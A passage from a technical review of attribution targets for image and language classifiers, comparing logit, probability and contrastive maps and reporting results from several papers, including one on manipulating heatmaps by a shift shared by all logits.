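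- Score matching pulls the gradients of the implicit log-density towards those of the data. In their approximation, it lowers the logits of noisy copies relative to the real image and keeps the gradients small.
- Anti-score-matching pushes the density away from the data.
- Gradient-norm regularisation only penalises large gradients.

To judge each implicit density, they started from random inputs, used gradient ascent to increase a class logit, and measured how often a separately trained classifier assigned the resulting inputs to that class.

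| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient-norm regularisation | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The order of the last two rows means little. In a sweep over score-matching settings, models with more than 70% accuracy had recognition scores from 40.72% to 85.64%. The drop with anti-score-matching is much larger than the differences among the other models.

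Srinivas and Fleuret then tested the maps by replacing the lowest-scoring pixels with the image's mean value and measuring the classifier's accuracy, which should hardly fall if those pixels were unimportant. The maps from score matching and gradient-norm regularisation did best, and those from anti-score-matching did worst. Because some models might tolerate missing pixels better than others, they also used all four sets of maps to choose which pixels to replace in images given to the ordinary ResNet. The maps from the two better density models again did best, even compared with the ResNet's own.

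These experiments are good evidence that the implicit density affects logit maps, but weaker evidence that a good density explains the maps of ordinary models, because the ordinary ResNet assigned higher density to noisy images than to real ones. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training would produce any alignment, and suggest that the training algorithm may itself discourage large gradients. It is also odd that one model's maps explain another model better than its own do. Maps that separate the object from its surroundings would pass that test with most classifiers, whatever features a particular classifier used.

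They advise avoiding logit gradients for interpretation, or at least using models trained with score matching or gradient-norm regularisation. They also recommend that deletion tests measure accuracy or probability, because a change in a logit partly measures the implicit density.

Loss gradients can also be manipulated. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapidly oscillating wave to the loss. With an amplitude of 0.001 and a frequency of 1,000, the wave changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 1. This method has to change the loss slightly, whereas a shared shift changes the logit gradients without changing the loss.

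### An altered image classifier

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, applied a shared shift to a real network. They used VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its last pooling layer produces a grid of activations in many channels. They summed the activations at the top-left position over all the channels, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit:

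t = 10 · Σₖ A₀₀ₖ

Here A₀₀ₖ is the activation of channel k at the top-left position. The alteration needed no training and no change to the images.

Lerma and Lucas show Grad-CAM maps for three classes. For the "soccer ball" logit, the altered network's map moves to the upper-left corner of the picture. For the "maze" logit, the original network highlights lines drawn on grass, while the altered network highlights the same corner. For a picture of a dog, the altered network's logit map is again in the corner. In all three cases, the maps computed from the probability are the same for both networks. Lerma and Lucas give no figures for a larger set of images, but the probability maps match regardless of which images are used. Subtracting one logit map from another removes the shared term, as in the result from *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*.

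The move to the corner is harder to explain. Standard Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the grid before weighting the feature maps. Averaging the gradient of t adds the same amount to the weight of every channel, which should brighten all the strongly activated regions, not just the corner. The published maps may come from a version of Grad-CAM that keeps the position of each gradient. The logit map changes with either version.

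More training wouldn't remove the shift, because the loss depends only on the probabilities and so its derivative with respect to t is zero. Lerma and Lucas add that retraining the altered network from the original's starting weights would give the same final weights. They warn that someone could place such a model in a public repository to undermine confidence in it, and that testing its predictions would not reveal the change.

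A heatmap that highlights something other than the object can still be correct. If a classifier recognises horses by a watermark that happens to appear on the horse photographs, a map highlighting the watermark reveals a real fault in the model. In the altered VGG19, however, the corner does not influence the answer in this way.

### A separate head for the heatmap

Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, propose to draw heatmaps from a second set of outputs that lacks shift invariance. They start from class activation mapping (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM. It applies to networks that average each of the last feature maps over the grid and then take a weighted sum for each class. The heatmap is the same weighted sum without the averaging:

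M(c) = Σᵢ wᵢ(c) Fᵢ

Here Fᵢ is the i-th feature map and wᵢ(c) is its weight for class c. Adding Δ to one feature map's weight for every class raises all the logits equally, so the probabilities stay the same. But the heatmap gains Δ · Fᵢ and brightens wherever that feature map is active. Oh and Noh call this additive logit shift.

They call it sign collapse when a large negative shift turns positive weights negative, so that evidence for a class appears to count against it. In their illustration, the probability of "bee eater", a kind of bird, stays at 0.3, but the highlighted region disappears. This is the same shift with a minus sign. Subtracting 4 times the fur feature from every logit in the three-class model would change the fur score for cat from 3 to −1.

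To fix this, they copy the structure of the classifier's head (its final layers) and train the copy from fresh weights, keeping the original head and the rest of the network fixed. The new head makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class by passing each output through a sigmoid. Adding the same amount to every output before the sigmoid would change these predictions, so the training loss constrains that shared amount. They then use the original head to choose an image's class and the new head to produce the heatmap, with any negative weights set to zero.

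Oh and Noh tested this on CUB-200-2011, which covers 200 bird species, and Stanford Cars, which covers 196 car models. They multiplied each image by its heatmap to fade the low-scoring regions, then measured the average percentage drop in the predicted class's score. A smaller drop is better. Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM in the table are variants of Grad-CAM.

| Network and method | Birds, original head | Birds, new head | Cars, original head | Cars, new head |
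|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CAM | 45.36 | 37.20 | 31.45 | 43.58 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 38.88 | 35.66 | 56.10 | 9.96 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ | 31.11 | 33.98 | 39.63 | 9.46 |
| VGG-16, Layer-CAM | 37.19 | 41.58 | 47.51 | 10.51 |
| ResNet-50, CAM | 44.17 | 13.86 | 48.86 | 3.77 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 46.38 | 19.07 | 29.53 | 3.66 |

Across both networks, both datasets and five methods, the drop improved in 17 of 20 comparisons. It got worse for VGG-16 with Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM on birds, and it got worse by 12.13 points with CAM on cars. The share of images whose score rose after masking improved in 18 of 20 comparisons and fell by less than one point in the other two. Oh and Noh acknowledge some minor reversals but describe the gains as "without exception or trade-offs", which their results contradict.

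Broad heatmaps also score better on this measure because they hide less of the image. Oh and Noh report that the new head's maps tend to spread over the whole object, so some of the improvement may come from the maps' size.

Other experiments in *Beyond Softmax* raise doubts about how much the sigmoid contributes. On ImageNet, Oh and Noh measured how often a box drawn around the heatmap matched the object's true position. With CAM on ResNet-50, the original head scored 60.80%. The new head scored 62.68% with its negative weights set to zero, but only 50.22% with them left in. Oh and Noh didn't try setting the original head's negative weights to zero, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new head from that of removing negative weights.

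The results also depend on how the training loss balances positive and negative examples. With Grad-CAM on VGG-16, the new head scored 59.43% when each positive example counted 999 times as much as a negative one, and 12.45% when the two counted equally. The original classifier was the same in both cases.

The new head therefore probably does not explain the original classifier. The two heads share the same features, so the heatmap can show where the network detects features that indicate a class. But the new head was trained on the labels, not on the original head's predictions. If the original head misclassifies a dog as a cat, the new head may give "cat" a low score, and its cat map would then explain a prediction that the new head didn't make. Oh and Noh report classification accuracy only for the original head, so there is no measure of how often the two heads agree. The method seems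 reasonable for locating objects, but someone who wants to know why the deployed classifier made a mistake should attribute an output of that classifier.

### What ordinary training produces

A good defence of logits is that Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, chose the shift in their altered models by hand. A deliberate alteration shows that such models are possible, but doesn't show that training usually produces them. Lerma and Lucas suggest that two training runs could produce models with equal probabilities and very different logit gradients, but they don't present such a pair.

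The way classifiers are trained gives a reason to expect such pairs to be rare. For one training image, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the last layer's weights for class k is (p(k) − y(k)) times the layer's input activations, where p(k) is the predicted probability and y(k) is the label. The probabilities and the labels each add up to 1, so these gradients add up to zero over the classes, and plain gradient descent never changes the average of the classes' weights. Weight decay shrinks that average towards zero, after which the average logit hardly varies from one image to the next.

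The three-class model has average weights of 2 for fur and 0.33 each for whiskers and background. Long training with weight decay would tend to remove these averages and leave cat with weights of 1, 0.67 and −0.33. The probabilities would stay the same, and fur would still rank above whiskers, but by a much smaller margin. Two runs that ended with the same probabilities would also have almost the same logits. The argument is weaker for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's update separately, so the updates no longer cancel exactly.

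Fixing the value of the shared term doesn't guarantee a useful map, however. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) trained classification heads on fixed, pretrained image networks. They first built two heads that differed only by a vector added to every class's weights, and used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain the same class with each head. Their test image was a grid of pictures from different classes. The picture of the explained class received 65.7% of the positive relevance in one map and only 11.9% in the other.

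That comparison is as artificial as the altered VGG19, but Gairola and colleagues also compared heads trained in the usual way. Heads trained with cross-entropy produced diffuse maps that often missed the object, while those trained with binary cross-entropy, the yes-or-no loss that Oh and Noh use, produced more concentrated maps. The pattern held across several pretrained networks and attribution methods. Gairola and colleagues suspect that shift invariance is the cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it because changing the loss also changes the probabilities. Unlike Oh and Noh, they explain the head that makes the prediction, so their maps describe the classifier in use.

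Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) also studied unaltered models in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* They tested the common assumption that the inputs with the largest logit gradients are the ones that matter for the task. On four image classification benchmarks, they found that models with standard training may "grossly violate" this assumption. A shift shared by all the logits is only one possible reason, but the result weakens the argument that logit gradients can be trusted as long as nobody has tampered with the model.

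### Which function counts as the model

Sundararajan and colleagues propose that an attribution method should give identical attributions to two functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks that give equal outputs for all inputs. They call this rule implementation invariance. A network may have more parameters than it needs to represent a function, so training can arrive at different parameters for the same function, and they argue that attributions shouldn't depend on which ones it finds.

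Whether logit attributions break the rule depends on what counts as the model's output. They break it if the model is the function from images to probabilities, because the original and altered three-class models are then equivalent but have different cat maps, (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 5). If the model is instead the function from images to logits, the rule doesn't apply, because the two models aren't equivalent. The cat logit is 4 in one and 9 in the other.

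Sundararajan and colleagues' definition of a network fits the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas also choose the probabilities, because classifiers learn from a loss that compares probabilities with labels. If the logits were the real outputs and the probabilities only a convenient display, the loss should compare the logits with target logits. Even loss functions that take logits as input apply a softmax internally before they compute the loss.

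But the training loss doesn't determine how people use the model afterwards. Suppose a company runs the three-class model and rejects any image whose highest logit is below 5, to filter out unfamiliar pictures. The original model would reject the furry animal, and the altered one would accept it because of the background. That system uses the logit as an output, so a score of 5 for the background is correct.

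For a user who sees only the predicted label, two models are equivalent if they always predict the same label. Under that definition, probability attributions also violate implementation invariance. Multiplying all the weights by 5 doesn't change the predicted label, but it nearly removes fur from the map for the probability of cat.

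## Explaining one class against others

Attributing the cat logit gives fur three times the score of whiskers, although fur doesn't help distinguish cats from dogs. A contrastive target corrects this by subtracting the logits of rival classes from the chosen class's logit. A single rival is called the foil. Contrastive targets differ in which rivals they include and how they weight them.

### Four ways to subtract the rivals

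Let c be the chosen class out of C classes. The four usual contrasts are:

- **One foil:** z(c) − z(f), where the user picks the class f.
- **The strongest rival:** z(c) − z(r), where r has the highest logit apart from c.
- **The mean of the rivals:** z(c) − Σₖ≠c z(k) / (C − 1).
- **The softmax-weighted average of the rivals:** z(c) − Σₖ≠c α(k) z(k), with α(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σⱼ≠c exp(z(j)).

The weights α are the probabilities that the model would give the rivals if c were not an option. When c is cat, the weights are 0.881 for dog and 0.119 for car. In all four contrasts, the subtracted weights add up to 1, so any term shared by all the logits cancels.

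| Contrast for cat | Fur | Whiskers | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus dog, the strongest rival | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Minus car | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Minus the mean of dog and car | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Minus the softmax-weighted average | 0.358 | 1 | −0.119 |

Whiskers always score 1 because they affect only the cat logit. The score for fur depends on how much weight the contrast gives the dog logit.

The mean gives the car the same weight as the dog, although the model assigns the car almost no probability. This problem gets worse with more classes. Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), compared the contrasts on a classifier of 200 bird species, where each rival class has a weight of 1/199 in the mean. The maps from the mean contrast looked almost the same as plain logit maps.

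Comparing a class with only its strongest rival has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out every other class. The maps for the two most probable classes are then exact negatives of each other. In one of Wang and Wang's pictures, the bird's head supports both the top class, "groove billed ani", and the third, "shiny cowbird". Only the weighted contrast shows that the head supports the cowbird more.

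For a single foil, subtracting logits gives the same result as subtracting log-probabilities, since log p(cat) − log p(dog) = z(cat) − z(dog). Subtracting probabilities gives a different result. The gradient of p(cat) − p(dog) gives fur a score of 0.047, because more fur moves probability from car to cat and dog, and more of it goes to cat.

### The weighted average and the log-odds

The gradient of the log-odds follows from differentiating the logit margin, m = z(c) − log Σₖ≠c exp(z(k)):

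∇m = ∇z(c) − Σₖ≠c exp(z(k)) ∇z(k) / Σⱼ≠c exp(z(j)) = ∇z(c) − Σₖ≠c α(k) ∇z(k)

This is the weighted contrast of the logit gradients. The gradient of the probability is a multiple of the same contrast, since ∇p = p(1 − p) ∇m.

The weights α have to stay fixed during differentiation. For cat, the weighted contrast is 4 − 2.762 = 1.238 and the log-odds are 0.873, so they are different functions of the input. If a program computes α from the logits and also differentiates through it, the scores become (−0.272, 1, 0.091), and fur and the background both have the wrong sign. Using the log-odds as the target avoids this mistake.

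Wang and Wang put the relationship into three propositions:

1. A two-class model can have one output with a sigmoid or two outputs with a softmax. Under gradient descent, the difference between the two softmax weight vectors is equivalent to the single sigmoid weight vector. Explaining only one of the two softmax logits therefore leaves out half of what the sigmoid version contains.
2. For gradient methods, the weighted contrast of the logit explanations is equivalent to an explanation of the probability. As the algebra above shows, the two differ in scale.
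3. For any linear rule of back-propagation, the user can combine the classes at the output or combine the finished maps, with the same result.

Because of the third proposition, a network with 1,000 classes requires only one backward pass from the probability or the log-odds, instead of 1,000 passes from the separate logits.

### Where the equivalence fails

The propositions rely on linearity, but several common methods include a nonlinear step. Grad-CAM, for example, ends with a ReLU. Suppose a region scores −1 for cat and −3 for dog before that step. The region favours cat over dog by 2, but the ReLU sets both scores to 0, removing the difference. Wang and Wang therefore removed the ReLU from Grad-CAM in their experiments. Users can keep it by subtracting the scores first and applying the ReLU once at the end, though the map still won't show regions that favour the rival class.

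Taking absolute values before subtracting causes a similar problem. If a feature has a gradient of 2 for the cat logit and −2 for the dog logit, its gradient for cat minus dog is 4. Subtracting one absolute-value saliency map from the other gives 2 − 2 = 0, so the result omits a feature that helps separate the two classes.

Path methods fail for another reason, which is that the weights α change between the baseline and the input. Wang and Wang cover Integrated Gradients only for ReLU networks with no bias terms and a baseline of zeros. In that case, Integrated Gradients of a logit equals gradient times input. The softmax lacks the property that makes them equal, so the result doesn't extend to the log-odds.

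The three-class model meets all of these conditions and still shows the gap. At a baseline of zeros, all the logits are 0, so dog and car each have a weight of 0.5. The dog's weight rises to 0.881 by the end of the path and averages 0.717 along it. Integrated Gradients of the log-odds is therefore (0.849, 1, −0.283), compared with (0.358, 1, −0.119) for the weighted contrast of the three logit maps. A contrast with one fixed foil avoids this problem because its weights are constant. If the foil is the strongest rival, the user should choose it at the actual input and keep it for the whole path, since another class may be strongest near the baseline.

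### Tests on image classifiers

Wang and Wang first tested the contrasts on nine convolutional networks with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each image, they made four gradient maps, one from the plain logit and one each from the mean, strongest-rival and weighted contrasts. They then moved every pixel up or down by a tiny amount, according to the sign of its score. Using the weighted contrast raised the target class's probability and the accuracy the most. Changes in the logit didn't match changes in accuracy.

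The second test used heatmaps from Grad-CAM and a related method on five datasets of similar-looking classes. Wang and Wang chose images whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two classes, they blurred everything except the pixels with positive scores, or everything except those with negative scores. They then measured the class's relative probability, its share of the top two classes' combined probability. If the map is good, this share should rise when the positive pixels remain and fall when the negative ones do.

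The results for the second class, with Grad-CAM on the network VGG-16, were:

| Dataset | Unblurred | Positive kept, logit | Positive kept, weighted | Negative kept, logit | Negative kept, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| Food | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
| Flowers | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 | 0.369 | 0.110 |
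| Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 | 0.405 | 0.102 |

The most striking result is in the bird row, where the second class gained slightly more from its supposed negative evidence than from its positive evidence under the logit maps. The blurring itself may account for part of that gain, because it probably makes the classifier less sure and pushes both shares towards one half. The weighted maps did better in every comparison, including those that replaced pixels with zeros or the average colour.

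#### The 2025 reproduction

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated these experiments with their own code. They found errors in the original paper's equation for changing the pixels, and Wang and Wang told them that the largest change allowed had been 0.003, not the 0.001 stated in the paper.

The main results held with these corrections. The weighted and strongest-rival contrasts raised the probability and accuracy, while the plain logit and the mean contrast raised the logit. In the blurring test on birds, the relative probability of the second class rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with logit maps and to 0.759 with weighted maps. Eriksson and colleagues blurred the same number of pixels for both kinds of map, which removes one possible source of bias.

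Wang and Wang reported that logit heatmaps contain much more positive area than negative, but Eriksson and colleagues found the reverse in every image they selected. They suspect that the two teams drew the maps differently, but the original paper doesn't describe how Wang and Wang drew theirs.

The contrast also made little difference when one class dominated. On bird images whose second class had a probability below 0.1, keeping the positive pixels changed the top class's relative probability from 0.985 to 0.981 with logit maps and to 0.979 with weighted maps. The weights α add up to 1 however confident the model is, so the effect of the contrast depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. In these images it often spread that probability thinly over many classes, whose maps partly cancel in the average. If one other class holds most of the remainder,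 the contrast can still change the map a lot.

Eriksson and colleagues extended the method to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as tokens. Grad-CAM mostly gave maps with no visible connection to the picture, whichever target they used. A method that traces attention, the mechanism by which patches exchange information, back through the layers worked better. On a picture of pad thai and rice, its maps highlighted the noodles or the rice depending on the class, and contrasting the classes made the maps more detailed. The evidence is a few selected pictures, without scores.

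Their main objection is that all the tests use the class probability to judge the maps, so a map derived from the probability should be expected to score best. For the pixel test, this is almost mathematically certain. If every pixel can change by the same tiny amount, following the sign of a number's gradient is the fastest way to raise that number. The weighted contrast has the same signs as the gradient of the probability, so it has to raise the probability fastest, just as the logit gradient has to raise the logit fastest.

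The blurring test is less circular because it makes large changes to the image, but its score depends only on the difference between the top two logits. The results are good evidence that logit maps are a poor guide to what separates two similar classes, but not that they explain the logit incorrectly. Wang and Wang conclude that logit maps are better at locating the object and probability maps are better at showing the contrast.

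### Contrastive relevance propagation

The earlier paper *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) added a contrast to layer-wise relevance propagation. Gu and colleagues found that the ordinary method gave almost the same map for each of an image's three most probable classes, and even for ten classes drawn at random from the top 100. In a picture with a zebra and an elephant, the maps for "zebra" and "elephant" both showed both animals. They attribute this to the ReLUs and pooling layers, which determine during the forward pass which neurons can receive relevance, whatever the class.

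Their remedy makes a second map for an opposing concept, such as "not zebra", subtracts it from the first, and sets negative results to zero:

max(0, R − R_dual)

They built the opposing concept in two ways. The first shares the zebra's score equally among all the other classes, which makes it similar to the mean contrast. The second doesn't use the other classes. It keeps only the zebra's output neuron and reverses the sign of the weights that feed it. This works because their propagation rule passes relevance only through positive weights. Under the basic rule, which divides each neuron's input by the total, the minus signs would cancel, and the maps for the zebra and the opposing concept would be identical.

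Both contrastive versions located objects better than the ordinary method. Gu and colleagues also covered a 9 × 9 patch at the highest-scoring pixel and measured how far the output of the correct class fell. On VGG-16, it fell by 0.371 with the ordinary method and only slightly more with the contrastive versions, by 0.384 and 0.391. With guided backpropagation, an older method, it fell by 0.448. The test measured only the correct class's output before the softmax, so it doesn't show whether the patch separates that class from others. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that maps for similar classes still look similar.

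### Pictures with several objects

When a picture contains more than one object, contrasting a class with all its rivals can mix up the question of where an object is with the question of why the network chose one name for it over another. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a picture whose top classes were cello (0.839), acoustic guitar (0.081), banjo (0.036), violin (0.021) and electric guitar (0.008). Cello and violin were competing names for one instrument, and the other three classes referred to a second instrument. Acoustic guitar dominates the weighted contrast for cello because it is the most probable rival, so the map mainly shows where the cello is, not why the network preferred cello to violin.

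Xie and colleagues therefore make the comparison in two stages. They group classes that often appear together among the network's top answers on the training images. They then contrast the groups with one another, and afterwards contrast the classes within each group. The logit of a group G is

z(G) = log Σₖ∈G exp(z(k))

The same function appears in the log-odds, where the group contains every other class. In the example, the first stage separated the two instruments. The second stage highlighted the bottom of the body as evidence for cello over violin, and the middle of the strings as evidence for violin over cello.

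They tested whether people could use the maps. For images with two easily confused classes, participants had to match each map to its class, so guessing should give about 50% accuracy. Half of the 120 participants were postgraduates on a machine learning course, and half were first-year undergraduates without experience of deep learning.

| Maps | Postgraduates | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| Each class explained separately | 45% | 40% |
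| Each class against all other top classes | 57% | 51% |
| Two-stage contrast | 83% | 75% |

These maps came from RISE, which hides parts of an image and doesn't use gradients. The method in the middle row also multiplied maps, whereas the two-stage method subtracted them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grouping. The first row is still a reason for caution about explaining each class separately, because people couldn't tell two classes apart from those maps.

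### Contrasting tokens

The choice of foil matters even more for language models, because they have so many possible next tokens. Yin and Neubig subtract the model's output for a foil token from its output for the predicted token and apply an ordinary attribution method to the difference. For gradient times input, the score of input token i is

xᵢ · ∇ₓᵢ (z(t) − z(f))

where xᵢ is the token's embedding, t is the predicted token and f is the foil. They define similar contrasts for the size of the gradient and for erasure, which sets a token's embedding to zero and measures the change in the difference.

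The same idea works for translation. English "it" can become "il" or "elle" in French, depending on the gender of the noun. When Yin and Neubig asked why a model had chosen "il" over "elle" for a vase, the contrast highlighted the French words "nouveau vase", which show that the noun is masculine. For the choice between the polite "votre" and the familiar "ton", it highlighted the polite forms "Vous" and "pouvez" earlier in the sentence. The plain explanation highlighted only English words, which carry no information about politeness.

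#### Tests with known evidence

Grammar can be used to judge these maps without the model's probabilities. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the plural "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". Yin and Neubig took such sentence pairs from BLiMP, a collection of grammatical tests, and checked whether the attribution scores ranked the deciding word highly. Their main measure, the mean reciprocal rank, averages 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked deciding word, so a perfect score is 1.

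With gradient times input on GPT-2, the results included:

| Grammatical test | Average distance to the deciding word | Plain | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun agrees in number | 2.90 | 0.497 | 0.860 |
| Verb agrees despite a distracting noun | 3.94 | 0.369 | 0.631 |
| Noun agrees with "this" or "these" | 1.00 | 0.983 | 0.603 |
| Verb agrees with a regular plural subject | 1.13 | 0.944 | 0.889 |

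The contrastive explanation did better than plain gradient times input on 7 of the 11 sets of sentences. In the other four, the deciding word was almost always right before the prediction. Plain gradient times input tends to highlight that position, so it gets those cases right whether or not the highlighting reflects the reason for the prediction.

Yin and Neubig conclude that contrastive explanations match the evidence better overall, but their full results are more mixed. On GPT-Neo, a similar but larger model, contrastive gradient times input did worse than the plain version on 8 of the 11 sets, although its average was slightly higher. Contrastive erasure did better than plain erasure on most sets for both models. So the benefit of a foil depends on the model and the attribution method.

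They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. Over 4,000 answers, accuracy was:

| Explanation shown | All answers | When GPT-2 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 49.8% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 52.3% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% |

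The foil added about 1.5 percentage points, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.050). When GPT-2 was wrong, the students did little better than chance with any explanation. The gain is much smaller than in the study by Xie and colleagues, but matching two maps to two labels, as in that study, is easier than predicting a model's answer.

#### Comparisons between methods

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) keeps the contrastive target but changes the method. Each layer of a transformer adds a vector to a running total, and the logits are a linear function of the final total, so the difference between two logits can be split into contributions from each layer. The method divides the attention layers' contributions among the tokens, and a fuller version also traces how the tokens mixed in earlier layers. In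 the paper's illustration, two intermediate vectors add 10 and 4 to a logit. If the word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, it contributes 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 to the logit.

On GPT-2 Small, both versions ranked the deciding word higher than contrastive gradients or erasure did, in BLiMP and two other datasets. The fuller version was better when the deciding word was far away. In one example sentence, the choice between "has" and "have" depended on the noun "report", which the gradient and erasure methods failed to identify. Their attributions also differed from each other, although all of these methods were applied to the same difference in logits.

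Ferrando and colleagues left out two of the BLiMP sets because many of their sentences contained a second clue. In "Many people have", either "Many" or "people" is enough to show that the verb should be plural. All such tests have the weakness that an attribution map can disagree with the expected answer and still correctly show what the model used.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tried to avoid that weakness by changing the text. They hid the highest-scoring 10% of an input's tokens, had a second language model fill the gaps with text meant to produce the foil label, and checked whether the prediction changed. If it didn't, they hid another 10%, up to half the text. A more faithful attribution should change the prediction with fewer tokens replaced. The foil was always the label with the second-highest logit.

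One test used sentences labelled positive or negative and a version of the language model Gemma-2b trained to classify them. One of the editing models had to replace 33.5% of the tokens when they were chosen by contrastive gradient size, 40.5% by contrastive gradient times input, 44.6% at random, and 45.7% by Integrated Gradients. With a general-purpose version of Gemma-2b, no method consistently beat random choice on news articles with four possible labels. All the methods used a contrast, so the study can't show whether contrastive targets are better than plain ones.

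The poor result for Integrated Gradients may partly reflect how Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh built its contrast. They divided the maps for the predicted label and the foil by their own lengths before subtracting. In the three-class model, this turns the cat map (3, 1, 0) into (0.949, 0.316, 0) and the dog map (3, 0, 0) into (1, 0, 0). The difference is (−0.051, 0.316, 0), so fur seems to count slightly against cat, and the scores no longer add up to the difference between the logits. Applying Integrated Gradients directly to z(t) − z(f) would have avoided the rescaling. They also used only five steps to approximate the integral.

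### Choosing a foil

The foil should come from the question being asked. If a user expected a particular answer, that answer is the natural foil. When the model makes a mistake, the foil is usually the correct class. Suppose the correct class for the furry input in the running example were car. The log-odds would be a poor target, because car has a weight of only 0.119 among the rivals. Cat minus car gives (3, 1, −1), which correctly shows that fur is the main reason the model didn't answer "car".

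Users with no particular alternative in mind can contrast the predicted class with its strongest rival or with all its rivals together. Xie and colleagues list other choices from earlier papers, including the prediction of a smaller model. The strongest rival is a reasonable default for image classes, but it can be trivial for tokens, because a vocabulary often contains several forms of one word. If the model predicts "black" and the strongest rival is "Black", the contrast explains only the choice of capitalization.

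If the foil is too different from the target class, the attribution won't show why the model chose the target over a similar class. For example, explaining the cat logit minus the car logit gives fur the highest score, much as explaining the cat logit alone does, and reveals little about why the model chose cat over dog. But a foil that is too similar hides the features both classes share. With dog as the foil, fur gets a score of zero, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model ignores it.

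Trying several foils helps, but Yin and Neubig show that users don't need to try thousands. They made contrastive maps for a set of common words, using 10,000 foils for each word, and grouped the foils whose maps were similar. With "he" as the prediction, "she", "her", "herself" and "hers" fell into one group. With "black", one group contained mostly colours and another mostly nationalities and places. The model uses similar evidence to favour the prediction over each foil in a group, so one foil from each group can cover the main distinctions.

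A group can also serve as the foil. Using the group logit from Xie and colleagues, the target is

z(c) − log Σₖ∈G exp(z(k))

This is the one-foil contrast when G contains one class, and the log-odds when G contains every rival class. A user who wants to know why a model wrote "he" and not a feminine pronoun can put all the feminine pronouns in G instead of choosing between "she" and "her".

As with the log-probability, a positive contrastive score can mean that a feature supports the chosen class, counts against the foil, or both. A user can separate the two effects by changing the feature and recording both logits, unless the logits changed because of a shift common to all classes.

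## Baselines and the difference being explained

A contrastive target compares two classes on the same input. Path methods such as Integrated Gradients also compare the input with a baseline. Their scores sum to the target's value at the input minus its value at the baseline, a property called completeness, so the total depends on both the target and the baseline.

In the three-class model, a baseline of zeros gives every class a logit of 0 and a probability of one third. Integrated Gradients for cat then gives:

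| Target | At the baseline | At the input | Total | Fur | Whiskers | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.333 | 0.705 | 0.372 | 0.203 | 0.237 | −0.068 |
| Log-probability | −1.099 | −0.349 | 0.750 | 0.430 | 0.463 | −0.143 |
| Log-odds | −0.693 | 0.873 | 1.566 | 0.849 | 1.000 | −0.283 |

The second row explains a rise of 0.372, not the full probability of 0.705. Whiskers account for 64% of that rise. Dividing their score by 0.705 would give 34%, which is misleading because 0.333 of that probability was already present at the baseline.

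### Why the targets no longer agree up to scale

At any one input, the gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds differ only by a factor that depends on p, but p changes along the path. For the probability, Integrated Gradients gives feature i a score of

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ p(α) · ∂log p/∂xᵢ dα

where the gradient is taken at the point α of the way from the baseline to the input. For the log-odds, 1 / (1 − p(α)) takes the place of p(α), and for the log-probability there is no such factor.

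In the example, the cat, dog and car logits along the path are 4α, 3α and α. The factor p(α) grows from 0.333 to 0.705, and 1 / (1 − p(α)) grows from 1.5 to 3.39. The probability and the log-odds therefore give the later part of the path more weight than the log-probability does.

The ratio of the features' gradients also changes along the path from the baseline to the input. Near the baseline, car is as probable as dog, so fur substantially increases the probability of cat by raising it above car, and the gradient for fur is 1.5 times the gradient for whiskers. By the end of the path, car has little probability left and the ratio is only 0.36. Fur's score is 93% of the whiskers score when the output is the log-probability, 86% when it is the probability, and 85% when it is the log-odds.

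These gaps are small, but Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, found larger ones in real text classifiers. They added artificial tokens to some training texts, let those tokens determine the label, and checked whether attribution methods ranked them highest. Switching from logits to probabilities made little difference to gradients or gradient times input, but it changed the results of Integrated Gradients. The algebra predicts this for their classifiers, which had two classes and computed the probability with a sigmoid.

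### What makes a baseline neutral

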